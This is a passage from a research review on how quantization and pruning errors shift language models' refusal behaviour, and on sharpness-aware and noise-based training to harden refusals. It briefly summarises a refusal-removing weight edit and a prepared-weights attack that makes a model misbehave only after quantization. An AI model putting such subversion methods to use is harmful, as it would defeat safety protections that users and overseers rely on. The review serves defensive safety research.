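Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, reported the most optimistic results on random changes. They moved the weights of aligned models in random directions and found a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which the model stays about as safe as before. Outside this region, safety drops sharply. The flip formula would produce the same shape if most refusals had wide margins of similar size.

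The basin describes what happens on average in random directions, but a small change in a particular direction can still make a model unsafe. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from Qwen 7B with one such edit.

In the same year, Gong, Liu and colleagues compared quantization with artificial weight changes of equal length in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Model Hard?* Kaya reports that they looked at general performance, and that the two had similar effects in some model families and different effects in others. Nobody had yet made such a comparison on models' full replies to harmful requests.

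### The matched-perturbation study

Kaya did so in November 2026 with Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data. The study began from the two significant 4-bit changes described in the previous section. Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks less often (400 prompts), and Qwen2.5-3B more often continued a harmful reply that had been started for it (562 requests).

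Kaya first needed to know how much the results change for unimportant reasons. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, so the software added no variation. Kaya then used the 8-bit copies, whose rates had hardly moved, as a null, a comparison in which nothing important should change. But an 8-bit copy isn't a perfect null. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined two models that each pick one of several options. Restarting one widely used program changed none of their decisions, but switching to 8-bit GGUF copies in the same program changed about 1%. The 4-bit copies changed at least five percentage points more decisions than any source of variation unrelated to quantization.

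Kaya's null also shows a weakness in the flip formula. Four extra bits make the rounding step about 16 times smaller, so the formula, with a single margin per prompt, would predict about a sixteenth as many changed labels at 8 bits as at 4. Kaya found between a third and just over half as many. For Qwen2.5-3B, for example, 9.6% of labels changed at 8 bits and 18.0% at 4 bits. The formula describes one decision at a time, so it understates how often a near-tie early in a reply changes the whole reply.

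For the main experiment, Kaya took the 4-bit rounding error of every weight matrix and built full-precision copies with altered versions of it. In the median matrix, the error was about 9% as long as the weights themselves. The alterations were:

- a mirrored error, with every sign reversed;
- shuffled errors, which keep the same values within each group of 64 weights but hand them to different weights;
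- Gaussian noise, scaled to the same length row by row;
- the real error at half and at twice its size.

To check this way of building copies, Kaya also added the unaltered error to the full-precision weights, and this reproduced the quantized models. The table shows how much the share of replies that the model judge rated harmful or compliant changed from the original model, in percentage points.

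| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to original weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

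The six random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. So the models showed no general tendency to become less or more compliant when their weights were disturbed. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect, although neither mirrored copy alone differed significantly from the original. The effect was also almost proportional to the error, at 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. The term *g*·*e* would produce all of these results.

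There is at most weak evidence of a curvature term. The part of Llama-3.2-3B's change that did not depend on the error's sign was −3.3 points, with an interval from −6.6 to 0.0. This estimate is in the direction of more refusal, so in this one case perturbing the weights did not reduce refusals on average.

A quality check based only on ordinary text prediction could miss the effect of the half-size error. That error barely changed the probability Llama-3.2-3B assigned to ordinary text, but it lowered the model's jailbreak compliance by 5.8 points. Random errors of the full size worsened Llama-3.2-3B's prediction of ordinary text more than real rounding did, but changed its jailbreak compliance less.

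Kaya also looked for a cause inside the models. The 4-bit error pushed Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from the refusal direction. In one copy with Gaussian noise added instead, the activations moved almost as far, but the model didn't become significantly more compliant.

### Random on average, fixed in each copy

Kaya concludes that each change depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size. This rules out the idea that any disturbance of that size weakens refusals. Rounding error could still act like random noise, because its effect may be like one draw from a wide distribution.

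The individual random copies in the table support that reading. One shuffle of the rounding errors moved Llama-3.2-3B by −7.3 points, and one Gaussian draw moved it by +6.5. The six draws have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real copy is just under two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B the standard deviation is about 2 points, and the real copy is nearly three standard deviations out. Both real copies are unusual draws, but Kaya ran the full set of controls only where a 4-bit copy had already shown a change, and had tried several models, formats and settings to find one. Such a search can be expected to turn up some unusual draws. Kaya acknowledges that six random copies are too few to settle whether real rounding errors are worse than noise.

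Random noise can shift a whole model's refusal rate because its effects on different prompts don't necessarily cancel. The converter rounds the weights once, and every harmful request then runs through the same changes. If the margins on different requests are sensitive to the same weights, an unlucky error lowers many of them together. This is plausible because changing one direction in the activations, the refusal direction, changes refusals on all sorts of requests. Each compressed copy can therefore be noticeably more or less compliant than its original, even if the average effect of many possible errors is zero.

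Other quantizers had mixed results, consistent with this picture. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's change (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). GPTQ shifted Llama-3.2-3B by −5.2 points. MXFP4, whose errors are almost unrelated to the default format's, shifted it by −16.0 but left Qwen2.5-3B unchanged. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly.

Three papers describe ways that compression error differs from random noise. Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, compared noise with real 4-bit errors on the margin for the first token of a reply. According to Kaya, noise predicted too few flips, though the refusals that broke were the ones with the smallest margins in the original model. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied 16 models and concluded that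 quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise to them. *HiFA4* (2026), on a 4-bit format for a model's attention computations, also found that direct conversion narrowed the gap between the two leading answers, even on questions that the model still got right.

Shrinkage alone can't flip any decision. If quantization multiplied every margin by 0.7, a refusal with a margin of 4 would fall to 2.8 and remain a refusal, though noise or a jailbreak could overturn it more easily. A uniform offset is more dangerous, because subtracting 1 from every margin flips every refusal with a margin below 1 and turns no compliant response into a refusal. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) looked for shrinkage in a decision model with 421 million weights and found an offset instead. The model is small and doesn't chat, so this is only a hint about refusals, but a shared error acting on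 similar margins would produce an offset.

Some inputs are also more sensitive to quantization than others, whichever quantizer a converter uses. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors that two methods made across a set of texts had an average correlation of 0.82. This is compatible with random noise, because it only measures whether the damage is large on the same texts. Under the noise model, *s* differs between prompts because the gradient does, so unrelated weight errors would still do the most damage on the same sensitive inputs.

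Honest compression can also be worse than random noise when the method relies on sample text, as GPTQ does. Ferrara shows, under simplified assumptions, that a behaviour the text never exercises can suffer larger margin shifts, because nothing in the sample leads the method to preserve it. If the sample contains no refusals, compression could therefore damage them more than random noise would, even though the error isn't aimed at them. This would fit Kadadekar's finding that the worst losses at 4 bits came from AWQ and GPTQ copies. Kaya's results with the same two methods are less clear, and Ferrara thinks ordinary chat text may protect refusals of blatant requests anyway.

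Kaya's study is narrower than its conclusions might suggest. It tests three small models from two vendors, using greedy decoding and cutting off replies at 128 tokens. Kaya alone did the human labeling, and only for the test in which the reply had already begun. The half-size and double-size errors don't correspond to any format that people use.

### Errors that someone has prepared

Rounding errors can be harmful. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that someone who controls a model's weights can prepare them so that the model behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone else quantizes it, even if that person is honest and uses a standard format. The same group later extended the attack to GGUF files.

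These results are evidence of what rounding can do when someone has arranged the weights for it, but we can infer little from them about how often it happens by accident. Hardening by the original developer offers limited help against such an attack, since an attacker can change the hardened weights before passing them on.

### Where pruning fits

Pruning sets a weight to zero, so the error is always the same size as the weight and has the opposite sign. Rounding errors, by contrast, are about as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the weight's sign.

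The error from pruning is also longer. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, deleting the half closest to zero produces an error about 27% as long as the matrix, nearly three times the 9% that Kaya measured for 4-bit rounding. Wanda's errors would be even longer, because it sometimes deletes a large weight whose input is weak. If pruning acted like noise, a refusal with a margin of 4*s* under 4-bit rounding would have a margin of only about 1.4*s* under this pruning, and its chance of flipping would rise from 0.003% to about 8%. The straight-line approximation is also less reliable for an error that long.

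The evidence on whether pruning acts like noise is thin and comes from decisions other than refusal. In Felicio's comparison, the pruning methods moved next-word margins about as much as noise that changed the predictions equally. But pruning methods that change similar numbers of decisions can do different amounts of harm. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, yet magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and Wanda raised it by 4.8. Khan and Tiwari fitted a straight line relating margins before and after compression, then used it to predict flips on new items. The predictions were within 1.1 points for rounding but off by as much as 9 for pruning and other ways of removing parts of the model.

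Nobody seems to have run Kaya's controls on a pruned model's refusals, though the experiment would be simple. One control would reverse the pruning error by doubling each weight that pruning deletes. Another would shuffle the error, applying the same changes to other weights in the same row.

### What each picture would justify

If compression error is like random noise, the developer should train refusals to hold on average under random weight changes about as large as rounding error, or widen the refusals' margins. If it is like a worst-case change, the developer should train against the most damaging nearby weights, as sharpness-aware minimization does. To a first approximation, both kinds of training favor a smaller gradient, because the typical shift and the worst shift both grow with |*g*|. However, the effect of random changes depends on the average curvature over all directions, while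 the effect of worst-case changes depends on the most sharply curved directions.

Random-noise training and worst-case training also differ in how large a change to train against. No model could withstand a worst-case error as long as a 4-bit rounding error, so worst-case training has to use far shorter changes. In a model with 3 billion weights, it can cover a shift five times the typical one with an error only about 1/11,000 as long as the rounding error. A developer who trains against much longer worst-case changes is preparing for an attacker and may make the model less useful.

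The evidence so far suggests that when quantization is not designed to cause harm, its error is more like random noise than a worst-case change. But each compressed copy has a single fixed error that applies to every prompt, so training that averages over many random errors could produce a model that is safe in a typical copy and unsafe in an unlucky one. It would be better to test each random error on a whole batch of harmful requests and give extra weight to the errors with the worst results. Training against the exact error of one known format is less likely to work, because a different quantizer at the same bit width can leave refusals unchanged or shift them in the opposite direction.

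Adding noise of equal size to every weight doesn't imitate pruning, which deletes some weights. A developer who expects people to prune the model would need to train it with weights removed.

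## Does training against worst-case weight changes make refusals sturdier?

The usual way to train a model against worst-case weight changes is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to improve performance on new data. SAM is also relevant to compression because it looks for flat regions, where the training loss rises slowly as the weights change, and rounding changes the weights. Ordinary rounding error is much closer to random noise than to the worst case, but a model that withstands the worst case should also withstand milder changes.

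### One step of SAM

Ordinary training lowers the loss *L* at the current weights *w*. SAM lowers the loss at the worst point within a distance ρ of them:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon)$$

Finding the exact worst point would cost too much, so each update approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at the current weights.
2. Shift the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, ε = ρ*g*/‖*g*‖.
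3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Suppose the loss depends on two weights as ½(*w*₁² + 25*w*₂²), so that it curves 25 times as sharply along the second. With ρ = 0.05:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 3 | 0.16 |
| First gradient | 3 | 4 |
| Shift | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gradient at the shifted point | 3.03 | 5 |

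Ordinary training would update the weights in the ratio 3 to 4, while SAM corrects the first weight 1% more strongly and the second 25% more strongly. Over many updates, this pushes the model away from places where the loss curves sharply. SAM requires a second forward and backward pass through the model for every update.

For a small ρ, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$L(w)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|+\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$$

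*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In the example, the three terms are 4.82, 0.25 and 0.03, and the loss at the shifted point is 5.09. (The sum slightly overstates the worst case unless the steepest direction is also the most curved.) SAM therefore penalizes both the slope and the curvature of the loss.

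SAM flattens the loss, but whether a refusal survives compression depends on its margin. DPO scales down an example's gradient as its margin grows. Suppose the margin has grown from zero to 10, and further training triples both the margin and its sensitivity to the weights. With β = 0.1, the scaling factor falls from 0.27 to 0.05, so the loss gradient roughly halves. The loss now looks flatter, but rounding would flip the refusal as easily as before. A flat safety loss therefore suggests that a refusal is sturdy but doesn't prove it.

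### Flat models compress better, by a varying amount

Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022), in *Train Flat, Then Compress*, tested the link between flatness and compression on BERT, an older model that classifies text instead of writing it. They fine-tuned copies with SAM and with Adam, a standard optimizer, then converted them to 8 bits with an off-the-shelf tool. These are average scores over three training runs:

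| Task | Adam, before → after | SAM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 67.6 → 56.8 | 67.9 → 65.7 |
| MNLI (the same question, with more data) | 84.4 → 78.2 | 84.7 → 83.5 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 60.5 → 56.0 | 59.1 → 54.9 |

SAM removed most of the loss on RTE and MNLI but did not help on CoLA. The SAM copies also varied less between runs, which matters for a developer who gets only one release.

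They also pruned the models, and the SAM-trained copies generally kept their accuracy at higher levels of pruning. Most of those experiments retrained the model after each round of pruning, which someone converting a model in good faith usually won't do. In a smaller test without retraining, both kinds of model kept their accuracy until about 30% of the weights were gone, and the SAM copies kept theirs longer as more weights were removed.

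One of their side results is more relevant to refusals. They gave pruned models a set of small behavioural tests, such as whether a model copes with typos, and found that individual abilities appeared and disappeared under pruning in both SAM and Adam models. SAM protected the average score on a task but not each behaviour, so it may not protect a particular behaviour such as refusal.

Other researchers have used SAM in quantization-aware training, which exposes the model to rounded weights during training. *Sharpness-aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) did this for image models and *SQuAT* (2022) for BERT. On one image network, ResNet-34, the gains over an earlier method were 0.9% at 4 bits and 0.2% at 2 bits. Such training requires choosing a format in advance, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do for everyone else. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network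 Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) argues for training the model to be flat before quantization, because releasing it in a sharp region limits how much any later quantizer can repair.

The gains look much smaller for language models. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, continued pretraining two small language models with 15 optimizers, then quantized them to 4 bits with AWQ. On Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights, quantization raised perplexity by 11.1% after training with AdamW (a close relative of Adam) and by about 10.4% when they added SAM. With Muon, a newer optimizer, their best SAM variant cut the increase from 11.0% to 10.2%. SAM didn't help with plain gradient descent.

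Such a comparison was misleading for the second model, a 124-million-weight GPT-2. Two SAM variants appeared to reduce the damage from 4.0% to 3.4%, but after quantization their perplexity was within 0.02 of every other copy trained with Muon or a variant of it. The damage looked smaller because their full-precision models were slightly worse to begin with.

### ShaPO: a worst-case step on a few neurons

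Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) applied SAM to safety training in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They argue that flattening the loss for every weight constrains parts of the model unrelated to safety. Their method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization), applies the worst-case weight change to only about 1% of neurons.

To choose the neurons, they train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the activations in the model's last layer whether a reply is safe. The probe learns one direction in activation space. Each neuron, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the activations, so they score each neuron by how closely its vector lines up with the probe's direction and keep the top 1%.

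To check their choice of neurons, they shifted those neurons in the worst direction and measured how much the safety loss rose. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the total increase, while the same number of random neurons accounted for far less. Concentration like this would also matter for ordinary rounding because, in a linear approximation, neurons that account for 80% of the worst-case increase account for about 64% of the variance that random errors cause in the loss.

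It is less clear that the probe finds refusal in particular. When Yang and colleagues translated the probe's direction into words, the results for Llama-3.2-3B were mostly swear words and insults. The results for the other three models were mostly neutral words, code fragments and scraps of other languages, with a few vulgar words. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least, the probe may be tracking crude or toxic text, which overlaps with refusing a harmful request but isn't the same.

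Training then follows the SAM recipe with one restriction. The first gradient covers only the selected weights *S*, and only those weights shift:

$$\varepsilon_S=\rho\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|}$$

The second gradient, at the shifted point, updates all the weights. ShaPO uses it on every fifth update and an ordinary gradient otherwise.

The method comes in two versions. Token-level ShaPO (ShaPO-T) puts the worst-case shift inside DPO or one of its relatives, so the loss still depends directly on the probabilities of the two replies. Reward-level ShaPO (ShaPO-R) brings in a separate reward model *R* that scores replies for safety. Its two scores give a target

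$$t=\sigma\big(\beta_r\,[R(y_w)-R(y_l)]\big)$$

for how likely the preferred reply is to be the better one. The model's own estimate is *p* = σ(*s*(*y_w*) − *s*(*y_l*)), where *s* is a score such as the log-probability of the reply. In that case the difference inside σ is just the refusal margin. Training minimizes the mismatch −[*t* log *p* + (1−*t*) log(1−*p*)] at the shifted weights. If the reward model sees little difference between two replies, the target is close to one half and training won't force a wide margin. This makes the method less sensitive to mislabelled data.

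Yang and colleagues trained four models with 2.8 to 8 billion weights on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of reply pairs labelled for safety, and tested them on four other collections of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate, averaged over these collections and two judge models, was 22.9% with DPO, 1.4% with ShaPO-T and 0.7% with ShaPO-R. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue, measured for the selected neurons, was 14.95 with DPO and 6.25 with ShaPO-T.

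### How much of ShaPO's gain comes from flatness

The headline versions differ from DPO in more than the SAM step. They build on Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to cope with unreliable preference labels, and Dr.DPO is far stronger than DPO by itself. The ablations on Llama-3-8B allow a fairer comparison. These are attack success rates on the four new collections, according to one of the judges:

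| Training loss | Without the SAM step | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| DPO plus reward model | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Dr.DPO plus reward model | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Switching from DPO to Dr.DPO, with no SAM and no reward model, cuts the failure rate from 28.8% to 3.7%. Adding the SAM step lowers the rate by 1 to 2.5 points in each case, though on the strongest base that is two fifths of the remaining failures. The best case for the method is Pythia-2.8B, the weakest model in the set, where the average rate was 23.9% with Dr.DPO and 7.7% with ShaPO-T. The paper has no equally clean ablation for that model.

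Choosing the right neurons mattered less than the argument for ShaPO would lead one to expect. With DPO as the base loss, SAM gave 26.8% when applied to all the weights and 26.3% when applied to the selected neurons. Applying it to random neurons gave 28.6%, about the same as no SAM. On requests like those in the training data, SAM on the selected neurons was slightly worse than plain DPO according to one judge and slightly better according to the other. The table doesn't include the spread between training runs, so a half-point gap could be chance.

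The Hessian figures also warrant caution. Dr.DPO alone lowered the largest eigenvalue to 9.50, achieving over 60% of the reduction from DPO to ShaPO-T. ShaPO also produced the widest margins during training, and a wider margin by itself lowers the curvature of a DPO-type loss.

What would that fall be worth against rounding? Yang and colleagues estimate the largest weight change that keeps the loss under a safety threshold τ as

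$$\delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau-L(w))}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

If nothing else changed, going from 14.95 to 6.25 would increase this distance by 55%, and going from Dr.DPO's 9.50 to 6.25 would increase it by 23%. Each bit removed doubles the rounding error, so these gains would offset the loss of roughly 0.6 and 0.3 of a bit. The conversion is rough because the formula covers worst-case changes to the selected neurons and assumes the gradient is zero, whereas a quantizer rounds all the weights. Still, it suggests a modest benefit, perhaps enough to help a model that is nearly safe at some bit width but not one that has collapsed.

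The published experiments don't test this estimate, since none of them quantizes or prunes a model. They cover new prompts and deliberately mislabelled training data, with up to 40% of the preferences flipped. ShaPO-R did best on the mislabelled data, but its reward model was trained on the original PKU-SafeRLHF labels, so the flips couldn't corrupt that signal. All the metrics concern safety, so they wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

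### Other sharpness-aware training in 2026

SAM has spread to other parts of post-training, mostly for reasons unrelated to compression. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to counter a known fault of DPO, which can make the preferred reply less probable during training even as its margin over the rejected reply widens. In safety training, this could make the model's refusals less likely in absolute terms.

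Their analysis suggests that adding SAM to DPO without adjusting it can backfire. DPO raises the probability of one reply and lowers that of another. In a simplified model, the usual SAM shift helps with the first but makes the fault worse for the second, where the shift has to point the other way. With the correct sign, SAM raised the probability of preferred replies in two small language models and slowed the fall of rejected ones. In safety training the rejected reply is the harmful answer, so slowing its fall may not be desirable.

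They avoid the second pass by shifting only the output layer, the last matrix, which turns activations into word scores. This adds almost no computation. It looks doubtful as preparation for rounding, since quantizers often leave that layer unrounded, as Geetika and colleagues did in their AWQ conversions.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) adds SAM to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers and rewards correct ones. Such training tends to make a model favour a few solutions. SAM counteracts this by slowing the growth of the probability gap between correct solutions. Refusal training needs a wide gap between good and bad replies, and according to the paper's analysis, SAM still lowers the probability of wrong answers. The paper does not test whether this holds for refusals.

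### Scaling, radius and usefulness

An old objection to flatness is that it depends on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, you can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. The loss becomes less sensitive to a shift of fixed size in the first layer and more sensitive to the same shift in the second, so the measured sharpness changes. Na and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Dinh and colleagues (2017). *QGen* (2024) reports that, in image networks, flatness measures are misleading unless they account for the size of the weights. With that correction, its quantized networks were flatter than the full-precision ones, the opposite of what earlier work on SAM and quantization had assumed.

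The objection can be answered for compression. A quantizer sets its step by the largest weight in a group, so multiplying a layer by 10 also multiplies its rounding errors by 10. Flatness should therefore be measured relative to the size of the weights. Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, scales the weight shift in this way and looks like a better match for rounding than the original SAM. The problem also has less effect on comparisons between fine-tuned copies of a single model, such as those for ShaPO, because light fine-tuning barely changes the scale of the weights.

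*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested whether ASAM preserves refusals when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is fine-tuned on harmless data, which can accidentally weaken a model's safety. ASAM limited the damage when the fine-tuning set was small but was less effective at 5,000 examples. In this experiment, the person fine-tuning the model has to use ASAM, so the result provides little evidence about whether it would help if a developer used it before release.

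The radius ρ is a harder problem. Na and colleagues used 0.05, a common choice, and Yang and colleagues' paper gives no value. In a model with 3 billion weights of typical size 0.02, the weights together have a length of about 1,100. A 4-bit rounding error 9% as long has a length of about 100, or 2,000 times ρ. Because SAM's shift points in the worst direction, it still changes the loss over 25 times as much as a typical random error of that length, if the straight-line approximation holds. By that measure 0.05 is more than enough. But SAM only evaluates the loss 0.05 away from the current weights, so it doesn't measure how the loss bends at a distance of 100. Kaya found that the effect of a 4-bit error was nearly proportional to its size, which is some reassurance, at least for small models.

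Geetika and colleagues prove that the error SAM may leave behind grows with the radius ρ, so simply increasing ρ has a drawback. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) proposes fixing how much the loss rises at the shifted point and letting the radius vary. A developer could then measure how much rounding raises the safety loss and fix the rise at that amount. Pruning can also weaken SAM. According to *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), if a developer prunes gradually during training and keeps ρ fixed, the average shift per remaining weight can shrink, so SAM's effect fades at the high levels of pruning where it would matter most.

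SAM does not always find flat regions, as Zhuang and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Their remedy, as described in *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), also minimizes the gap between the loss at the shifted weights and at the original weights.

Flattening everything can also make the model less useful. In Geetika and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the two variants that used a full second pass ended with a perplexity of 24.55, slightly worse than plain Muon's 24.41, and took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long per epoch. ShaPO flattens only what matters for safety. Its attack success rate was lowest with 1% of neurons selected and rose again with more, which fits the idea that too much flattening does harm. Training still took longer with ShaPO-T, at 89 minutes on Llama-3-8B compared with 46 for DPO. That extra time is acceptable for a developer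 who trains once and releases a model that thousands of people will convert, provided the refusals hold up better afterwards.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) measures attack success after real quantization, down to 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). But its hardening stage uses random weight changes to estimate how to improve the model, without SAM's worst-case step.

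## Does training with random noise make refusals sturdier?

Ordinary rounding errors behave more like random noise than like the worst-case changes that SAM prepares a model for. Adding random noise during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway prepares it for these errors more directly. Researchers have added noise to the weights and to the activations, but in both cases it is hard to separate the benefit of the noise from that of the extra safety training that comes with it.

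### What averaging over noise does to the loss

Noise training replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby ones. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν on every weight, the smoothed loss is

$$L_\nu(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[L(w+\varepsilon)]\approx L(w)+\tfrac{\nu^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(w)$$

The slope cancels out because each weight is as likely to move up as down. This leaves the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvature over all directions. SAM instead penalizes the slope and the curvature in the most curved direction.

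Training with random noise doesn't change the average update on a quadratic loss. The two-weight loss that illustrated SAM, ½(*w*₁² + 25*w*₂²), has a Hessian trace of 26 everywhere, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds about 0.03 to the loss at every point. Noise pushes a model toward a region only if the curvature is lower there.

The curvature of a safety loss does vary. A simple one is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the refusal margin, and the DPO loss has the same shape. With σ as in the DPO loss, the trace is

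$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\|\nabla m\|^2-(1-\sigma(m))\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 m$$

The first term penalizes the margin's sensitivity to the weights, because that sensitivity lets small rounding errors flip a refusal. The second penalizes a margin that curves downward, since random errors would lower such a margin on average.

Both penalties shrink as the margin grows. The factor σ(*m*)(1 − σ(*m*)) is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.1 at 2 and 0.0066 at 5. If the noise typically shifted the margin by 1 and training halved that shift, the loss would fall by 0.094 for a refusal with a margin of 0 but by only 0.0025 for one with a margin of 5. The model therefore gets almost no push to make refusals with large margins sturdier.

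Larger noise restores the training pressure to make refusals sturdier. Storing the weights with two fewer bits roughly quadruples the typical shift, to 4, and a refusal with a margin of 5 then flips about 11% of the time. Its average loss under this noise is about 0.28, compared with 0.007 without noise. (The curvature formula gives only 0.06, because it fails for shifts this large.) A developer who wants refusals to survive harsh compression therefore has to train with noise about as large as the harshest rounding.

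Training with noise can also lower the smoothed loss just by widening the margin, as ordinary safety training does, so the comparison with noise-free safety training matters.

### Ten steps of noisy refinement

*Aligned but Fragile* builds on zeroth-order optimization, which works out how to change a model from loss values alone, without computing a gradient. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction *v*, with one bell-curve number for each weight.
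2. Measure the safety loss with the weights moved a little way along *v*, and again with them moved the same distance the other way.
3. Step towards whichever side had the lower loss, in proportion to the difference.

As a formula, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{L(w+\nu v)-L(w-\nu v)}{2\nu}\,v$$

Averaged over many directions *v*, this estimate equals the gradient of the smoothed loss. If the two losses are 0.32 and 0.30 and ν is 0.001, the factor in front of *v* is 10, so the update subtracts ten times the learning rate times *v* from the weights.

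A single estimate is extremely noisy because, in a model with 8 billion weights, a random direction has only about 1/90,000 of its length along the true gradient. The researchers therefore make the model safe with ordinary training and add only a short refinement afterwards. The paper includes a proof that one refinement step shrinks the gap between the average loss under noise and the loss without it. The proof assumes that ordinary training has fully converged, and the step size it allows shrinks as the number of weights grows.

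The full procedure starts with 100 steps of ordinary safety fine-tuning on 800 examples. The researchers then score each layer by how much the safety loss rises when they add noise to that layer alone, plus a weighted term for how much it rises when they quantize that layer alone. Finally, they apply ten zeroth-order updates to only the few layers with the highest scores, which were layers 24, 12, 31 and 29 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refinement took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 for the ordinary training, and used a third of the memory.

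They tested the model on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, with three judges. The table shows attack success rates in percent, first from HarmBench's classifier and then from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier made by Meta. For the last two rows, they picked the layers using two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Uncompressed | W4A16 | W4A4 | Weight noise, level 2 |
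|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.7 / 8.3 | 21.0 / 18.3 | 25.7 / 37.0 | 16.7 / 22.3 |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7 / 5.7 | 9.0 / 8.3 | 14.7 / 25.0 | 12.0 / 10.7 |
| Then refining all layers | 6.7 / 5.7 | 6.7 / 5.7 | 14.0 / 19.7 | 12.0 / 10.7 |
| Then refining the highest-scoring layers | 7.0 / 5.7 | 9.0 / 7.3 | 12.3 / 17.7 | 10.7 / 9.7 |
| Then refining SNIP's layers | 7.0 / 5.7 | 11.3 / 9.3 | 16.7 / 23.3 | 10.7 / 9.7 |
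| Then refining Wanda's layers | 7.0 / 5.7 | 13.7 / 12.0 | 19.3 / 26.3 | 10.7 / 9.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the 100 ordinary steps, which cut HarmBench attack success under 4-bit weights from 21.0% to 9.0%. They also made the model sturdier, reducing the increase in attack success caused by quantization from 10.3 points to 2.3. However, they raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

Refining the highest-scoring layers did not change the 9.0% rate. Under W4A4, it cut Llama Guard's rate from 25.0% to 17.7%, the largest gain from that version. The rates move in steps of about a third of a point, the size of one prompt in a set of 300, so this gain is about 22 prompts and most of the others are fewer than ten. The layer scores also depend on quantization, so the W4A16 and W4A4 tests are not fully independent of the method.

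The results in the last four rows are harder to attribute to sturdier refusals. These models were almost identical before quantization, with perplexities of 9.41 to 9.42, yet their HarmBench rates under W4A16 ranged from 6.7% to 13.7%. Two of the four did worse than the model with no refinement. Refining all the layers should protect mainly against weight noise, but it changed none of the attack success rates under weight noise at level 2.

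One explanation is that refinement moves the weights slightly in nearly random directions, too little to affect the full-precision model but enough to change which way some weights round. Each version then gets a different rounding error. Kaya's random copies suggest that different errors of the same size can shift compliance by several points in either direction, so some versions may have done better just by chance.

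To test whether ten more steps of any kind would help as much, the researchers compared 100 ordinary steps plus ten refinement steps with 110 ordinary steps. Refinement gave lower average attack success under quantization and both kinds of noise. This controls for extra training, but it doesn't rule out luck in how the weights were rounded. A better control would replace the ten refinement steps with random weight changes of the same size and repeat the experiment several times.

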